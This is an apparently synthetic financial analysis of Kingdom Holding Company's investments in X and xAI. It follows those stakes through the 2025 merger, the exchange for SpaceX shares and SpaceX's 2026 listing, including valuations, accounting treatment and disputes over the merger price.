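# Kingdom Holding Company after the 2025 merger of X and xAI

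## Kingdom Holding and its two stakes before March 2025

Kingdom Holding Company (KHC) is a Saudi investment company based in Riyadh. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal founded it in 1980 and is still its chairman and majority owner. Its shares have traded on the Tadawul, the Saudi stock exchange, since 2007. KHC held separate stakes in X and xAI, two companies controlled by Elon Musk, until he merged them in March 2025. The merger left KHC with shares in a single parent, XAI Holdings. X is the social network that Musk bought as Twitter in 2022 and later renamed. xAI is an artificial intelligence company that he founded in 2023. It makes the chatbot Grok, which people can use inside X or on its own.

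The merger's importance to KHC depends on how large the company's two stakes were beforehand. The published figures are easy to misread because many combine KHC's shares with the prince's personal holdings.

### Owners and portfolio

The prince owns 78.13% of KHC, and the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, owns 16.8%, as Darasha reported for Zawya in March 2026. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the PIF, according to Euronews (2022). The prince owned 95% of KHC until the PIF bought its shares in 2022. The table of directors' shareholdings in Kingdom Holding Company's *Annual Report 2024* still lists him with 3.52 billion of the company's 3.71 billion shares, although the timeline in the same report includes the PIF's purchase. The PIF's head of securities investments sits on KHC's board and on the five-member committee that approves its main investments.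 The state fund therefore has some say in what KHC buys, though the prince has enough votes to overrule it at a shareholders' meeting.

KHC put the gross value of its assets at SAR 71.3 billion ($19 billion at the fixed rate of 3.75 riyals to the dollar) at the end of 2024. Shares in other companies made up 43% of that, hotels 31%, and land and buildings the rest. KHC owned 1.06% of Citigroup, which it has held shares in since 1991, 16.2% of Banque Saudi Fransi and 37.1% of the low-cost airline flynas. It also owned 23.75% of the hotel company Four Seasons, 6.8% of the French hotel group Accor, all of the George V hotel in Paris and 59% of the Savoy in London. It had 35.7% of the company building the Jeddah Tower, a skyscraper of more than 1,000 metres.

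Net asset value (NAV) is KHC's own estimate of what all its assets are worth, less its net debt. It was SAR 59.9 billion at the end of 2024 and SAR 78 billion a year later, according to Kingdom Holding Company's *Integrated Annual Report 2025*. Shareholders' equity in the audited 2024 accounts was much lower, at SAR 38.9 billion. Much of the gap comes from carrying values, the amounts at which the accounts record investments. For hotels, land and large strategic stakes, these can be far below any market estimate. KHC's share of Four Seasons, for example, had a carrying value of SAR 2.8 billion but would be worth about SAR 8.9 billion at the $10 billion valuation that KHC quotes for the whole hotel group.

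### The Twitter stake, 2011 to 2022

KHC bought Twitter shares alongside the prince, whose personal investments are held in a separate vehicle, the Private Office. Most public statements give only their combined holding.

Kingdom Holding Company (KHC) and the prince are separate owners. When KHC bought Citigroup shares from him for $449.6 million in December 2023, it disclosed the purchase as a related-party transaction and put it to a shareholders' vote. Under US disclosure rules, however, the prince counted KHC's Twitter shares among those he controlled in his filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), because he could elect most of KHC's directors.

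Prince Alwaleed and KHC announced their first purchase of Twitter shares, a joint investment of $300 million, in December 2011 (Kingdom Holding Company, *Prince Alwaleed & Kingdom Holding Co. Make a $300 Million Investment*, 2011). Primack (2011) reported in *Twitter doesn’t really raise money from Saudi prince* that they bought the shares from existing insiders, so Twitter received none of the money.

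KHC's share of the combined investment was small. In November 2013, the month Twitter listed in New York, KHC put it at 16.7%, according to Argaam's *Kingdom Holding owns 16.7% of the combined investment in twitter* (2013). A sixth of $300 million is $50 million, the sum Smith gave for KHC's 2011 purchase in a Reuters report of October 2015. The prince must then have paid about $250 million himself. The 2013 announcement also gives a market value of just over SAR 500 million ($133 million) for the combined investment, which would be less than half of what the two had paid. That figure is more plausible as the market value of KHC's sixth alone, and it is not a purchase price.

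KHC and Prince Alwaleed both bought more Twitter shares in the late summer and autumn of 2015. KHC paid another $50 million, which Smith reported as doubling its stake to 0.72% of the company. This brought its total outlay to $100 million, and Al Eqtisadiah's *من تويتر إلى SpaceX .. رهان المملكة القابضة يتضاعف 7.6 مرة* (2026) gives the same two instalments. Their combined holding was then 34,948,975 shares with a market value of $1 billion, according to Kingdom Holding Company's *Prince Alwaleed & KHC Increase their Investment in Twitter* (2015). In another SEC filing, the prince reported holding about half of his personal stake in his own name and half through a revocable trust.

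The second round of buying brought the holding to its final size in 2015, and KHC stated at the time that the total included the shares from 2011. This second round probably explains why some accounts date the whole stake to 2015. KHC itself has done so, including in its 2024 annual report.

| | KHC | Prince Alwaleed personally | Combined holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in 2011 | $50 million | about $250 million | $300 million |
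| Shares from October 2015 | 4,848,897 | 30,100,078 | 34,948,975 |
| Value at $54.20 a share, October 2022 | $263 million | $1.63 billion | $1.89 billion |

In April 2022 Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $54.20 a share in cash. In a letter of 4 May, which the prince described in the SEC's *Schedule 13D* (2022), he and KHC committed to exchange all their Twitter shares for shares in Musk's acquisition company, instead of taking the cash, just before the takeover closed. They made the exchange on 27 October, as he reported in the SEC's *Schedule 13D (Amendment No. 1)* (2022). The New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in Twitter before the market opened the next morning.

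By rolling over its Twitter shares, KHC gave up $263 million in cash, 2.6 times what it had paid, and kept a minority stake with no public market. KHC said the decision was in line with its long-term strategy and told the Tadawul that it had no relevant effect on its accounts, according to Argaam's *Kingdom Holding rolls over 4.85 mln shares in Twitter* (2022).

Argaam's *Kingdom Holding, Prince Alwaleed roll over SAR 7 bln stake* (2022) reports that KHC and the Private Office also announced that they were jointly the second largest investor after Musk. Later accounts have tended to omit "jointly". KHC's 2024 annual report describes KHC alone as the second largest investor, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia’s Kingdom Holding Buys $400 Million Stake in xAI* reports that the prince moved all 35 million shares through KHC. KHC owned 14% of those shares, so treating the $1.89 billion as its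 own money overstates its stake about sevenfold.

### The xAI purchases of 2024

KHC bought into xAI twice in 2024, paying SAR 1.5 billion ($400 million) each time. It bought new shares in funding rounds, so this time the money went to the company itself. The rounds, Series B and Series C, raised $6 billion each, and KHC supplied a fifteenth of each. Kingdom Holding Company (2024) gave xAI's valuation as $25 billion in Series B and $45 billion in Series C, a rise of 80%. KHC announced the second purchase on 25 December, two days after the round closed. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Morgan Stanley, BlackRock and the sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Oman also took part in Series C.

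KHC could not give shareholders financial data for xAI's previous three years because xAI was too new, according to Argaam's *KHC acquires stake in xAI for SAR 1.5B* (2024). KHC said it invested because of its partnership with Musk and its policy of taking early stakes in emerging technologies.

Kingdom Holding Company (KHC) paid for its xAI shares from internal resources. According to its annual report, it sold SAR 3.7 billion of long-term share investments during 2024 and spent SAR 3.05 billion on new ones, nearly all of it on xAI, an unlisted company with no published results. It cut its positions in Citigroup, Telefonica and the mining groups BHP and Rio Tinto, all listed companies that paid dividends. Its dividend income fell by a fifth, to SAR 786 million, which it attributes to those sales.

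### X and xAI in the accounts at the end of 2024

KHC carried both stakes at fair value, its estimate of the price they would fetch in an orderly sale. Accounting rules rank such estimates by the evidence behind them. Level 1 uses a quoted price in an active market, as for Citigroup shares. Level 3, which applied to both X and xAI, relies on at least one important input that can't be observed in a market. KHC had also chosen to record changes in the stakes' value in other comprehensive income, a treatment called fair value through other comprehensive income (FVOCI). These gains and losses change shareholders' equity but never enter reported profit, even when KHC sells, although dividends still count as profit.

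xAI stood in the accounts at SAR 4.2 billion ($1.12 billion), against a cost of SAR 3 billion. The sum is simple to reconstruct. The $400 million from Series B had grown by 80%, to $720 million, and the $400 million from Series C had only just gone in. The calculation works if $25 billion was xAI's value after it received the Series B money and $45 billion its value before it received the Series C money. KHC gives $51 billion as the value after Series C, which would make its stake about 2.2% of xAI. The evidence for this price was recent, and outside investors had put up most of the money. The resulting gain of SAR 1.2 billion was almost as large as KHC's entire net profit for the year, SAR 1.24 billion, and because of the FVOCI treatment none of it was in that profit.

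The price of X had much less support. The relevant note mentions only a privately held social media company, but this is identifiable as X because the amount, SAR 985 million ($262.7 million), is almost exactly the value of KHC's 4,848,897 shares at Musk's price of $54.20. KHC had therefore not written X down. It is also unlikely to have written the stake down and back up in between, since its net loss on all Level 3 FVOCI investments in 2023 was only SAR 2.4 million.

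Kingdom Holding Company (KHC) justified the figure mainly by a purchase by X's majority shareholder, Musk, who had invested a further $150 million at about the same price and was willing to buy out other minority holders on those terms. KHC concluded that it needed no discount for the small size of its stake or for the difficulty of selling it. But Musk controlled X and had set the $54.20 price himself, so his purchase shows what he would pay and little about what an outsider would. A firm offer to buy at that price has some value to a holder who wants to sell, but the note contains nothing about how firm Musk's offer was. KHC valued its Russian oil and gas shares much more cautiously, taking 70% off the Moscow price because of legal obstacles to selling them.

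KHC's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, approved the accounts without reservation on 17 March 2025 and singled out only goodwill and brands for special attention. Writing off the X stake completely would have reduced KHC's shareholders' equity by only 2.5%.

The two stakes were together worth SAR 5.2 billion ($1.38 billion), about 7% of KHC's gross assets and somewhat less than a quarter of its FVOCI investments. KHC's Citigroup stake alone was worth slightly more. Level 3 assets, whose values are based on estimates, rose within a year from 6% of the FVOCI investments to 26%, almost entirely because of xAI.

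By this point, KHC's stake in xAI was also worth about four times its stake in X. The prince may well have personally held more in X than in xAI. His X shares were worth $1.63 billion at the price KHC used. KHC has stated that he also took part in xAI's Series B round, but it did not give the amount.

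## The March 2025 merger and how it converted the stakes

On 28 March 2025 Musk announced that xAI had acquired X. He valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, and X's owners received shares in the combined company instead of cash. The $33 billion is the value of X's equity, which Musk calculated by valuing all of X at $45 billion and subtracting $12 billion of debt. *xAI and X Merge in a $113 Billion Transaction* (2025), published by Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm on the deal, gives the same figures.

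Legally, a parent company acquired both X and xAI, although Musk described the deal as xAI buying X. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025) named the parent as XAI Holdings. The exact terms became public a year later, after Musk's rocket company SpaceX had bought XAI Holdings and prepared to list its shares. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), X and the original xAI both became wholly owned subsidiaries of the parent. KHC therefore exchanged its stake in xAI as well as its stake in X.

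X's debt remained in place, so xAI's former owners now shared the burden. Bensinger reported in *Musk's social media firm X bought by his AI company* that Espen Robak, founder of the valuation firm Pluris, thought X's lenders would profit from the merger.

### Dividing the new company

In an all-stock merger, the ownership split depends only on the ratio of the two companies' valuations. X's former owners together received 33/113 of XAI Holdings, or about 29%, and xAI's former owners received the other 71%. These percentages would have been the same if Musk had doubled both valuations.

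An investor who owned a fraction *a* of xAI and a fraction *b* of X received (80*a* + 33*b*)/113 of the new company. For example, a hypothetical investor with 1% of xAI and 3% of X would have had stakes valued at $0.8 billion and $0.99 billion. Together they would have made up $1.79 billion of the combined $113 billion, or about 1.58%.

Each share of X Holdings, the company through which Musk and his co-investors owned X, became 2.776 shares of XAI Holdings, while each share of the original xAI company became one.

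X also owned part of xAI before the merger. SpaceX lists 1 billion shares in xAI's first funding round, Series A, of which X held 250 million. The merger's share exchange excluded those shares. The price and valuation of xAI's Series C round in December 2024 imply that xAI had about 2.36 billion shares in all, so X owned roughly a tenth of it. At the merger price, the stake was worth about $8.5 billion, a quarter of X's equity value. The published valuations don't show whether Musk counted the stake in the value of both companies. If he did, xAI's other owners received closer to 68% of the combined company than 71%.

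### What KHC received

KHC's new holding can be calculated from the exchange ratios and the share prices in xAI's funding rounds. KHC had paid $400 million for Series B shares at $11.97 each and $400 million for Series C shares at $21.65 each. For X, the calculation assumes that in 2022 X Holdings issued one share for every $100 of Twitter stock that investors rolled over.

| KHC's old stake | Old shares | XAI Holdings shares for each | New shares |
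|---|---|---|---|
| X, from $263 million of Twitter stock | 2.63 million | 2.776 | 7.3 million |
| xAI Series B | 33.4 million | 1 | 33.4 million |
| xAI Series C | 18.5 million | 1 | 18.5 million |
| Total | | | 59.2 million |

A later disclosure supports this result. In February 2026 SpaceX exchanged each XAI Holdings share for 0.1433 SpaceX shares, and in May it split each SpaceX share into five. On those terms, 59.2 million shares become 42.4 million. KHC reported owning that number in June 2026, according to Arab News' *Kingdom Holding’s SpaceX stake jumps nearly 53% to $6.8bn after IPO* (2026). If each Twitter share had become one share of X Holdings, KHC would have had about 46.8 million. The $100 assumption is therefore very probably right.

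Only 12% of KHC's new shares came from X. X's common stock became common stock in XAI Holdings, while the xAI shares remained preferred stock of the same series. Preferred stock carries a liquidation preference, a right to be paid before common shareholders if the company is wound up, which for Series B and C equals the original purchase price. KHC therefore kept a prior claim to the $800 million it had put into xAI but had no such protection for its former X stake.

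The merger valuations put an XAI Holdings share at about $34. At that price, the shares KHC received for its xAI stake were worth $1.76 billion, up from $1.12 billion at the end of 2024. The shares it received for its X stake were worth about $250 million, slightly less than before. In total, KHC held about $2.0 billion in shares, or 1.8% of the new company.

### Who gained if the ratio was wrong

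If Musk priced X too high relative to xAI, he moved value from xAI's owners to X's owners. An investor with the same percentage of both companies would have lost on xAI exactly what it gained on X. KHC owned about 2.2% of xAI and 0.8% of X, so its gain on X would have offset only part of its loss on xAI.

The fund manager Fidelity, which had backed Musk's 2022 takeover, estimated that X lost about 70% of its value afterwards, according to AGBI's *Gulf investors 'rewarded' as Musk's xAI absorbs X* (2025). If X's equity was worth about $10 billion, 70% less than the merger price, and xAI was worth $80 billion, X's owners should have received 11% of the new company instead of 29%. An investor with shares only in xAI would have lost a fifth of their value. KHC would have lost about an eighth of the value of its combined stake, or some $230 million, because its X shares offset part of the loss.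 The invented holder, with three times as large a percentage of X as of xAI, would have gained.

Prince Alwaleed would also have gained on the X shares he held personally. He held more than six times as many as KHC did, and on the same assumptions he would have gained over $700 million on them. His interests in the exchange ratio therefore differed from those of KHC's other shareholders, including the PIF, though he would also have borne 78% of KHC's loss through his stake in the company.

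### The dispute over X's price

No independent buyer and seller negotiated the ratio. SpaceX confirms that Musk held a majority of the votes in both companies, and a single team at Sullivan & Cromwell represented Musk, xAI and X. Because Musk controlled both sides, SpaceX treats the merger as an internal reorganisation and keeps X's assets at their old book amounts. In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer records what it bought at the price it paid and must write the amount down later if that price proves too high. SpaceX's accounts therefore cannot be used to check the $33 billion.

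Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Bensinger that the $45 billion valuation was no coincidence, since it was $1 billion more than Musk's takeover had cost in 2022. The higher price allowed Musk to present the investment as a success. Ahmad Shadid, founder of the AI company o.XYZ, told AGBI that the valuation reflected "strategic priorities" rather than X's market standing, but did not offer his own valuation. He pointed to X's loss of advertisers and its shift towards subscriptions.

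X was doing better by then than when advertisers were leaving. Turner (2025), in *Musk says his xAI startup bought X at $33 billion valuation*, cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that X's worldwide advertising sales would rise 16.5% in 2025, to $2.26 billion. That would be the first annual growth since the takeover, though $45 billion is still about 20 times that amount. The banks that had lent Musk $13 billion for the takeover had also sold all of that debt in the month before the merger, after being unable to for two years.

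The best evidence for the price is a funding round. According to Turner, Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that X had raised close to $1 billion of new equity at about its 2022 valuation. Outside investors' money would be a much better guide to X's value than Musk's own estimate. But KHC's 2024 accounts mention a further $150 million from Musk at about the same price. If that was part of the same round, outsiders put in that much less.

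X's stake in xAI also makes Fidelity's estimate look too low for March 2025, but only if one accepts xAI's $80 billion valuation. A 70% markdown leaves X's equity worth about $10 billion, barely more than its xAI shares alone. The $80 billion valuation was 57% higher than in the Series C round three months earlier, though close to the figure of around $75 billion that Musk had discussed with investors in February. If he overpriced both companies by the same proportion, the merger still divided the combined company fairly between their owners.

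Other commentators defended the deal on strategic grounds. Fabrizio Carpanini, a corporate partner at the law firm Dorsey, told AGBI that it rewarded the 2022 investors with "a slice of a bigger pie" and access to an AI platform. Winston Ma, an adjunct professor at NYU School of Law, expected Musk to find synergies between AI models, media data, software and hardware across his companies. Shweta Khajuria of Wolfe Research considered the deal positive for both businesses. These are reasons to combine X and xAI, and they would apply almost as well if X's owners had received 15% of the new company. Access to AI also matters less for KHC, which already had most of its money in xAI.

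### No vote for investors

According to an unnamed xAI investor who spoke to Bensinger, Musk did not ask investors for approval. Musk told them that X and xAI had already been working closely together and that the deal would take this further. The investor was not surprised, and saw the merger as Musk consolidating control over his own companies. This is one person's account, but it fits with Musk holding a majority of the votes in both companies. KHC's stakes were too small to block the deal even if investors had voted on it.

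Prince Alwaleed wrote in a post on X that he had requested the merger. He may well have urged Musk to combine the companies, since the two had been business partners for years, but there is no independent confirmation that his request influenced the decision.

### The prince's $4-5 billion

In the same post, the prince wrote that his companies were the second-largest investors in X and xAI. He expected the value of "our investments" to reach $4-5 billion after the deal.

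That figure can't refer to KHC alone, whose shares were worth about $2.0 billion at the merger valuations. The prince's personal X shares add about $1.5 billion, for a combined $3.5 billion before counting whatever he bought for himself in xAI's Series B round. A later disclosure points to a similar total. KHC and the prince together owned 0.63% of SpaceX around the time of its June 2026 listing, according to Gulf Times' *Saudi Prince Alwaleed sees wealth soar as SpaceX bet pays off* (2026), and KHC's own share was 0.34%. If they held XAI Holdings shares in the same proportion in March 2025, their combined holding was worth about $3.7 billion. The prince's range therefore covers both owners and is a little high at the merger price, though he was describing what he expected.

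### The "second-largest investor" claim

Asharq Al-Awsat had already described KHC as the second-largest investor in both companies in its December 2024 report on the Series C purchase.

For X, the claim is correct only if it refers to the combined holding of $1.89 billion. At least two other investors invested more than KHC's own $263 million: the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, with $500 million according to Fortune (2022), and the Qatar Investment Authority, with $375 million according to AGBI.

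A 2024 court filing named almost 100 entities with stakes in X, many of them apparently funds under the same management, according to Newstracs (2024). Any ranking of shareholders therefore depends on which holdings one adds together. EnterpriseAM puts the combined holding at 4% of X, which is roughly $1.89 billion divided by the $44 billion takeover price. Debt covered part of that price, so the share of X's equity was higher, probably between 5% and 6%.

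The claim is much weaker for xAI. KHC's $800 million had bought about 52 million shares, while X held 250 million. Even if X's shares are counted as Musk's, since he controlled X, early investors may have owned more than KHC. Series A shares cost only $1 each, so anyone who had put more than $52 million into that round would have held a larger stake. KHC also bought only about 6% of the Series B shares and 7% of the Series C shares, so another investor could easily have bought more in either round. KHC may still have been second if Musk owned most of Series A and the later rounds were spread across many investors, but neither KHC nor the prince has published the figures to show it.

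### No stock exchange announcement

KHC does not appear to have filed anything with the Saudi stock exchange about the merger. In early May 2025, the Saudi Exchange's *Kingdom Holding Co* page listed no announcements between the company's annual results and dividend on 17 March and a proposal about its reserves on 29 April. The two later announcements on the list do not concern the merger either.

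Three months earlier, KHC had announced through the exchange that it had bought $400 million of xAI shares. Argaam's *KHC says xAI revaluation increases NAV by SAR 11.6B* (2026) reports that it also made an announcement when SpaceX bought XAI Holdings in 2026. KHC made no such announcement in March 2025, possibly because no cash changed hands. But at the merger valuations, its two stakes had gained about $630 million (SAR 2.4 billion) since the end of 2024, nearly twice its net profit for that year.

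In its *Notes to the consolidated financial statements* for 2025, Kingdom Holding Company reports a single investment in X.AI Holdings Corp, which it describes as an artificial intelligence company. The note on that investment covers the later exchange into SpaceX shares but does not mention the merger with X.

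## What the combined stake became and what it was worth

KHC owned shares in XAI Holdings for less than a year. SpaceX bought the company with its own shares in February 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq in June. KHC's stake was worth about $2.0 billion at the prices Musk chose for the March 2025 merger, and $7.25 billion at the market price on 30 June 2026. KHC recorded the increase in two steps, at the end of 2025 and after the listing.

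| Date | Value of KHC's stake | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | $1.38 billion (SAR 5.2 billion) | KHC's accounts, X and xAI added together |
| 28 March 2025 | about $2.0 billion (SAR 7.5 billion) | Musk's merger valuations |
| 30 September 2025 | about $1.4 billion (SAR 5.2 billion) | calculated from a later KHC filing |
| 31 December 2025 | $4.47 billion (SAR 16.75 billion) | KHC's accounts |
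| 31 March 2026 | $4.47 billion (SAR 16.76 billion) | KHC's accounts |
| 12 June 2026 | $6.83 billion (SAR 25.6 billion) | first closing price on Nasdaq |
| 30 June 2026 | $7.25 billion (SAR 27.2 billion) | closing price on Nasdaq |

These figures leave out the prince's personal holdings.

### The exchange for SpaceX shares

The February deal valued XAI Holdings at $250 billion and the enlarged SpaceX at $1.25 trillion, according to a KHC filing to the Saudi stock exchange reported by Argaam. XAI Holdings' owners therefore received a fifth of the enlarged company. KHC's stake of about 1.8% in XAI Holdings became about 0.36% of SpaceX. By mid-June it had fallen to 0.34%, probably because SpaceX had issued new shares, including at its listing.

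KHC received 42.4 million SpaceX shares and carried them at about $105 each, adjusted for the share split in May. That equals about $75 for each XAI Holdings share, compared with $34 at the merger with X less than a year earlier. Musk controlled both sides of both deals, so neither the $250 billion valuation in this one nor the $33 billion for X resulted from independent bargaining.

By June, KHC held Class A common stock in SpaceX. It no longer had the liquidation preference that had protected the $800 million it put into xAI. Losing that protection mattered little because the stake was by then worth several times that amount.

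### How late the accounts were

KHC told the exchange in February that the new valuation would raise its NAV by SAR 11.6 billion compared with the stake's carrying value in its latest interim accounts, for 30 September 2025. The stake was valued at SAR 16.75 billion at the end of 2025, so its September value was about SAR 5.15 billion, or $1.4 billion. The accounts had valued X and xAI at almost exactly that amount at the end of 2024, so KHC had apparently left the value unchanged through three sets of quarterly accounts.

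The audited figures in Kingdom Holding's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* support this. KHC began the year with SAR 5.70 billion of Level 3 FVOCI investments and recorded a gain of SAR 12.52 billion on them. About SAR 0.96 billion of the gain came from investments that KHC moved to Level 1 during the year, almost certainly the Russian shares it had previously valued at a 70% discount. This leaves a gain of about SAR 11.56 billion on the XAI Holdings stake for the year. This is the same as the gain since September, so KHC recorded practically none of it in the first nine months.

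KHC's quarterly totals are consistent with this timing, although the Saudi Exchange does not publish a separate line for the stake. Total comprehensive income, which includes gains such as those on FVOCI investments as well as profit, was between SAR 2.4 billion and SAR 3.2 billion in each of the first three quarters of 2025. The annual figure implies about SAR 12.0 billion in the fourth quarter.

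At the merger valuations, the stake was worth about SAR 2.4 billion more than KHC's September figure, a difference of about 5% of shareholders' equity. KHC had some reason to be cautious about the merger price, because Musk had set it himself, but only three months before the merger KHC had relied on a purchase by Musk to justify its valuation of X. KHC states that its valuation team discusses such estimates at least every six months, so June 2025 was an obvious time to revise the figure. The accounts were at least two quarters behind the merger price, and further behind the stake's real value if outside investors were already paying more than $34 a share.

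### The year-end value and the February price

In note 10.1 of its 2025 accounts, KHC classes the stake as Level 3 and says it based the year-end valuation mainly on recent private transactions between independent, knowledgeable and willing parties. The note does not identify the transactions or give a price. KHC says a 5% change in the valuation would change the stake's value by about SAR 0.83 billion.

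The note also covers the February merger, which KHC treats as a "non-adjusting event". Under the accounting standard IAS 10, a company changes its year-end figures for a later event only if it provides evidence of conditions that already existed at the year end. If the merger did not provide such evidence, its price should not have determined the December value. Yet KHC's December figure works out to about $75 per XAI Holdings share, the same price as in the February exchange.

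KHC's other statements also connect the two. In February, it attributed the SAR 11.6 billion uplift to the merger valuation. In March, its annual results release attributed the same SAR 11.6 billion to the "xAI–SpaceX latest funding round" and counted it as a gain for 2025 (Kingdom Holding, 2026). The merger took place in the first quarter of 2026 but added almost nothing to the stake's value in that period. KHC's FVOCI investments fell 7% that quarter, mainly because of listed shares (Kingdom Holding, 2026).

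KHC very probably used either the merger price or a funding round at nearly the same price. The valuation would be sound if it came from a funding round close to the year end in which outsiders set the price. KHC may also have meant "non-adjusting" to cover only the swap of one company's shares for another's, since it states later in the note that it still presents the investment as xAI. If the price came from the merger, however, the description of the parties as independent does not fit, because Musk was on both sides.

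The results release also describes the uplift as more than three times the stake's 2024 carrying value. The uplift was actually 2.2 times that value, which brought the stake to 3.2 times its 2024 carrying value.

In the annual results, Talal Almaiman, KHC's chief executive, presented the revaluation as an example of the company's ability to find exclusive private investments. Adel Alabdulsalam, the chief financial officer, attributed an SAR 18 billion improvement in the FVOCI reserve mainly to the new valuation and to strong stock markets. The gain on the XAI Holdings stake made up almost two thirds of that improvement and was more than five times KHC's record net profit of SAR 2.1 billion, none of which came from the stake.

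Deloitte, which had by then replaced PricewaterhouseCoopers as auditor, approved the 2025 accounts without reservation. It listed the valuation of unquoted investments as a key audit matter, one of the issues needing most attention. Its valuation specialists reviewed KHC's method and compared its main estimates with public data, and the auditors repeated the calculations, which makes an arithmetical mistake unlikely. But Deloitte did not identify the transactions behind the price either, so an outside reader can't judge how independent those transactions were.

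### The June 2026 listing

SpaceX sought to raise $75 billion by selling shares at $135 each, according to Zawya's *Saudi Kingdom Holding updates valuation of SpaceX stake*. The shares began trading on 12 June and closed that day at $160.95. KHC published the new value of its stake two days later, when the Saudi market reopened. Arab News reported that the new value was almost 53% above the carrying value. Slightly more than half of that gain came from the offer price, and the rest came from the first day's trading.

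By 30 June the share price had reached $170.86, according to Kingdom Holding's *Shareholder equity grows 17% YTD to 68.2 billion on portfolio strength* (2026). KHC moved the stake from Level 3 to Level 1 and applied no discount for the lock-up, the period after a listing when existing holders may not sell. Deloitte's review of the half-year accounts found nothing wrong, but a review is much more limited than an audit, according to Kingdom Holding's *Independent Auditor’s Report on Review of the Interim Financial Information* (2026). That limitation matters less for a stake with a public price.

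Al Eqtisadiah calculated that, by the first day's close, the stake was worth 7.6 times the $900 million KHC had spent on it over the years. The exchange ratios can be used to divide that value among KHC's original investments.

| Original investment | Cost | SpaceX shares | Value at $160.95 | Multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2011 and 2015 | $100 million | 5.2 million | $0.84 billion | 8.4 |
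| xAI Series B, 2024 | $400 million | 23.9 million | $3.85 billion | 9.6 |
| xAI Series C, 2024 | $400 million | 13.2 million | $2.13 billion | 5.3 |
| Total | $900 million | 42.4 million | $6.83 billion | 7.6 |

Almaiman said in August that the listing had vindicated a conviction KHC had held for fifteen years, since its first Twitter investment. KHC gave up $263 million in cash for its Twitter shares in 2022, and the shares that replaced them were worth more than three times as much at the first close. But about 87% of KHC's total gain came from the xAI shares, which it had bought only two years before the listing.

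### Figures for the combined holding

Published figures for the combined holding were $7.5 billion in December 2025 and $9.2 billion in February 2026, well above the $4-5 billion the prince had predicted when X and xAI merged. In May, KHC gave a lower figure of $8.32 billion for its 0.63% of SpaceX, based on the company's $1.25 trillion valuation. KHC said the holding would be worth $10.55 billion if SpaceX were worth $1.75 trillion, according to Eye of Riyadh's *Kingdom Holding, Prince Alwaleed’s combined stake in SpaceX may top $10.6B* (2026).

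The fall between February and May has no published explanation. KHC didn't cause it by selling shares, since the 42.4 million it reported in June equal the full number it should have received in the exchange. The February figure may have been a rougher estimate.

The May percentage and value do not quite match, because $8.32 billion is 0.67% of $1.25 trillion. KHC probably multiplied the number of shares by the February price but calculated the percentage from a larger, more recent share count. In that case, the combined holding was about 79 million shares, of which the Private Office owned roughly 37 million. About 32 million of the Private Office's shares would have come from the prince's former Twitter shares. If the remaining 4 million or so came from xAI's Series B round, he had invested roughly $70 million of his own money in that round.

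### Why KHC's shares fell after the listing

KHC's shares rose by as much as 5.8% on 14 June, Mariyam reported for Reuters in *Kingdom Holding jumps on SpaceX stake disclosure*. They then closed down 6.4% at SAR 13.50, although SpaceX had gained 19% on its first day of trading. Al Eqtisadiah's *سبيس إكس" يصعد .. و"المملكة القابضة" يهبط 6% تحت ضغط سؤال التسييل* (2026) links the fall to the question of whether KHC will turn the stake into cash, and not necessarily to doubt about SpaceX's value or the quality of KHC's portfolio.

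Investors had also bought before the listing. KHC's shares had risen from SAR 7.96 at the start of the year to about SAR 14.4, adding SAR 24 billion to its market value. The stake had gained less than SAR 9 billion over its year-end carrying value, and only about SAR 20 billion over the much lower September figure, the latest investors had when the year began. The first day's trading in New York therefore gave buyers little reason to pay more, and some existing investors had large profits to take.

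Very few KHC shares are traded, which exaggerates such price movements. The prince and the PIF together own about 95% of the company, so the day's price depended on trading in the remaining 5%, worth about SAR 2.5 billion.

After the fall, KHC's market value was about SAR 50 billion, and the SpaceX stake was worth half of that. Fortune (2026) had reported a similar proportion that morning. If investors counted the stake at its full market price, they were valuing everything else KHC owned, after debt, at about SAR 24 billion, while KHC had valued the same assets at SAR 61 billion at the end of 2025. Alternatively, investors may have discounted the SpaceX shares as well, since they can't receive any of that money until KHC sells the shares and pays it out.

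### What a 10% fall in SpaceX would do

A 10% fall in SpaceX shares from their 30 June price would reduce the stake's value by SAR 2.7 billion ($725 million). This would lower KHC's shareholders' equity by 4.0% and its NAV by 3.0%, before any tax effect. Reported profit would not change, because KHC holds the stake at FVOCI, but the loss would be four and a half times the SAR 602 million the company earned in the first half of the year. At the end of 2024, a 10% fall in the value of both X and xAI would have reduced KHC's equity by 1.3% and its NAV by 0.9%.

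If the shares returned to the $135 offer price, they would be down 21% from the June level, and KHC's equity would fall by SAR 5.7 billion, or about 8%.

The stake made up 30% of KHC's NAV at the end of June 2026, up from 21% six months earlier and 9% at the end of 2024. KHC announced that its NAV rose 15% in the first half of 2026, and the stake produced about 90% of that increase.

SpaceX's share price now affects KHC's equity every quarter, with each $1 change adding or removing $42.4 million. SpaceX shares fell 2.2% between 10 and 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026), after a quarter in which the company earned $4.4 billion but spent far more on new equipment and facilities.

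### When KHC can sell

The lock-up runs for up to 180 days from the listing on 12 June, so the last restrictions end around 9 December 2026. KHC's half-year release in August contained no plan to sell. Almaiman described the company's model as finding promising businesses early and holding them "with patience", which suggests he was in no hurry to sell.

Because of the FVOCI treatment, a sale would show up in the number of shares KHC holds, its cash and its debt, rather than in its profit. Third-quarter profit did fall 61.7% to SAR 304 million, as Al Eqtisadiah's *أرباح "المملكة القابضة" السعودية تهوي 62% في الربع الثالث* (2026) reported, but mainly because the same quarter of 2025 had included the reversal of an earlier write-down.

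KHC has not depended on selling SpaceX shares to pay its shareholders. It paid a special dividend of about SAR 1 billion in July, during the lock-up. Its net debt was SAR 10.9 billion at the end of June, and selling 40% of the stake at the June price would have raised enough to repay it.

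## Exposure to Grok and to the data centres, and influence over them

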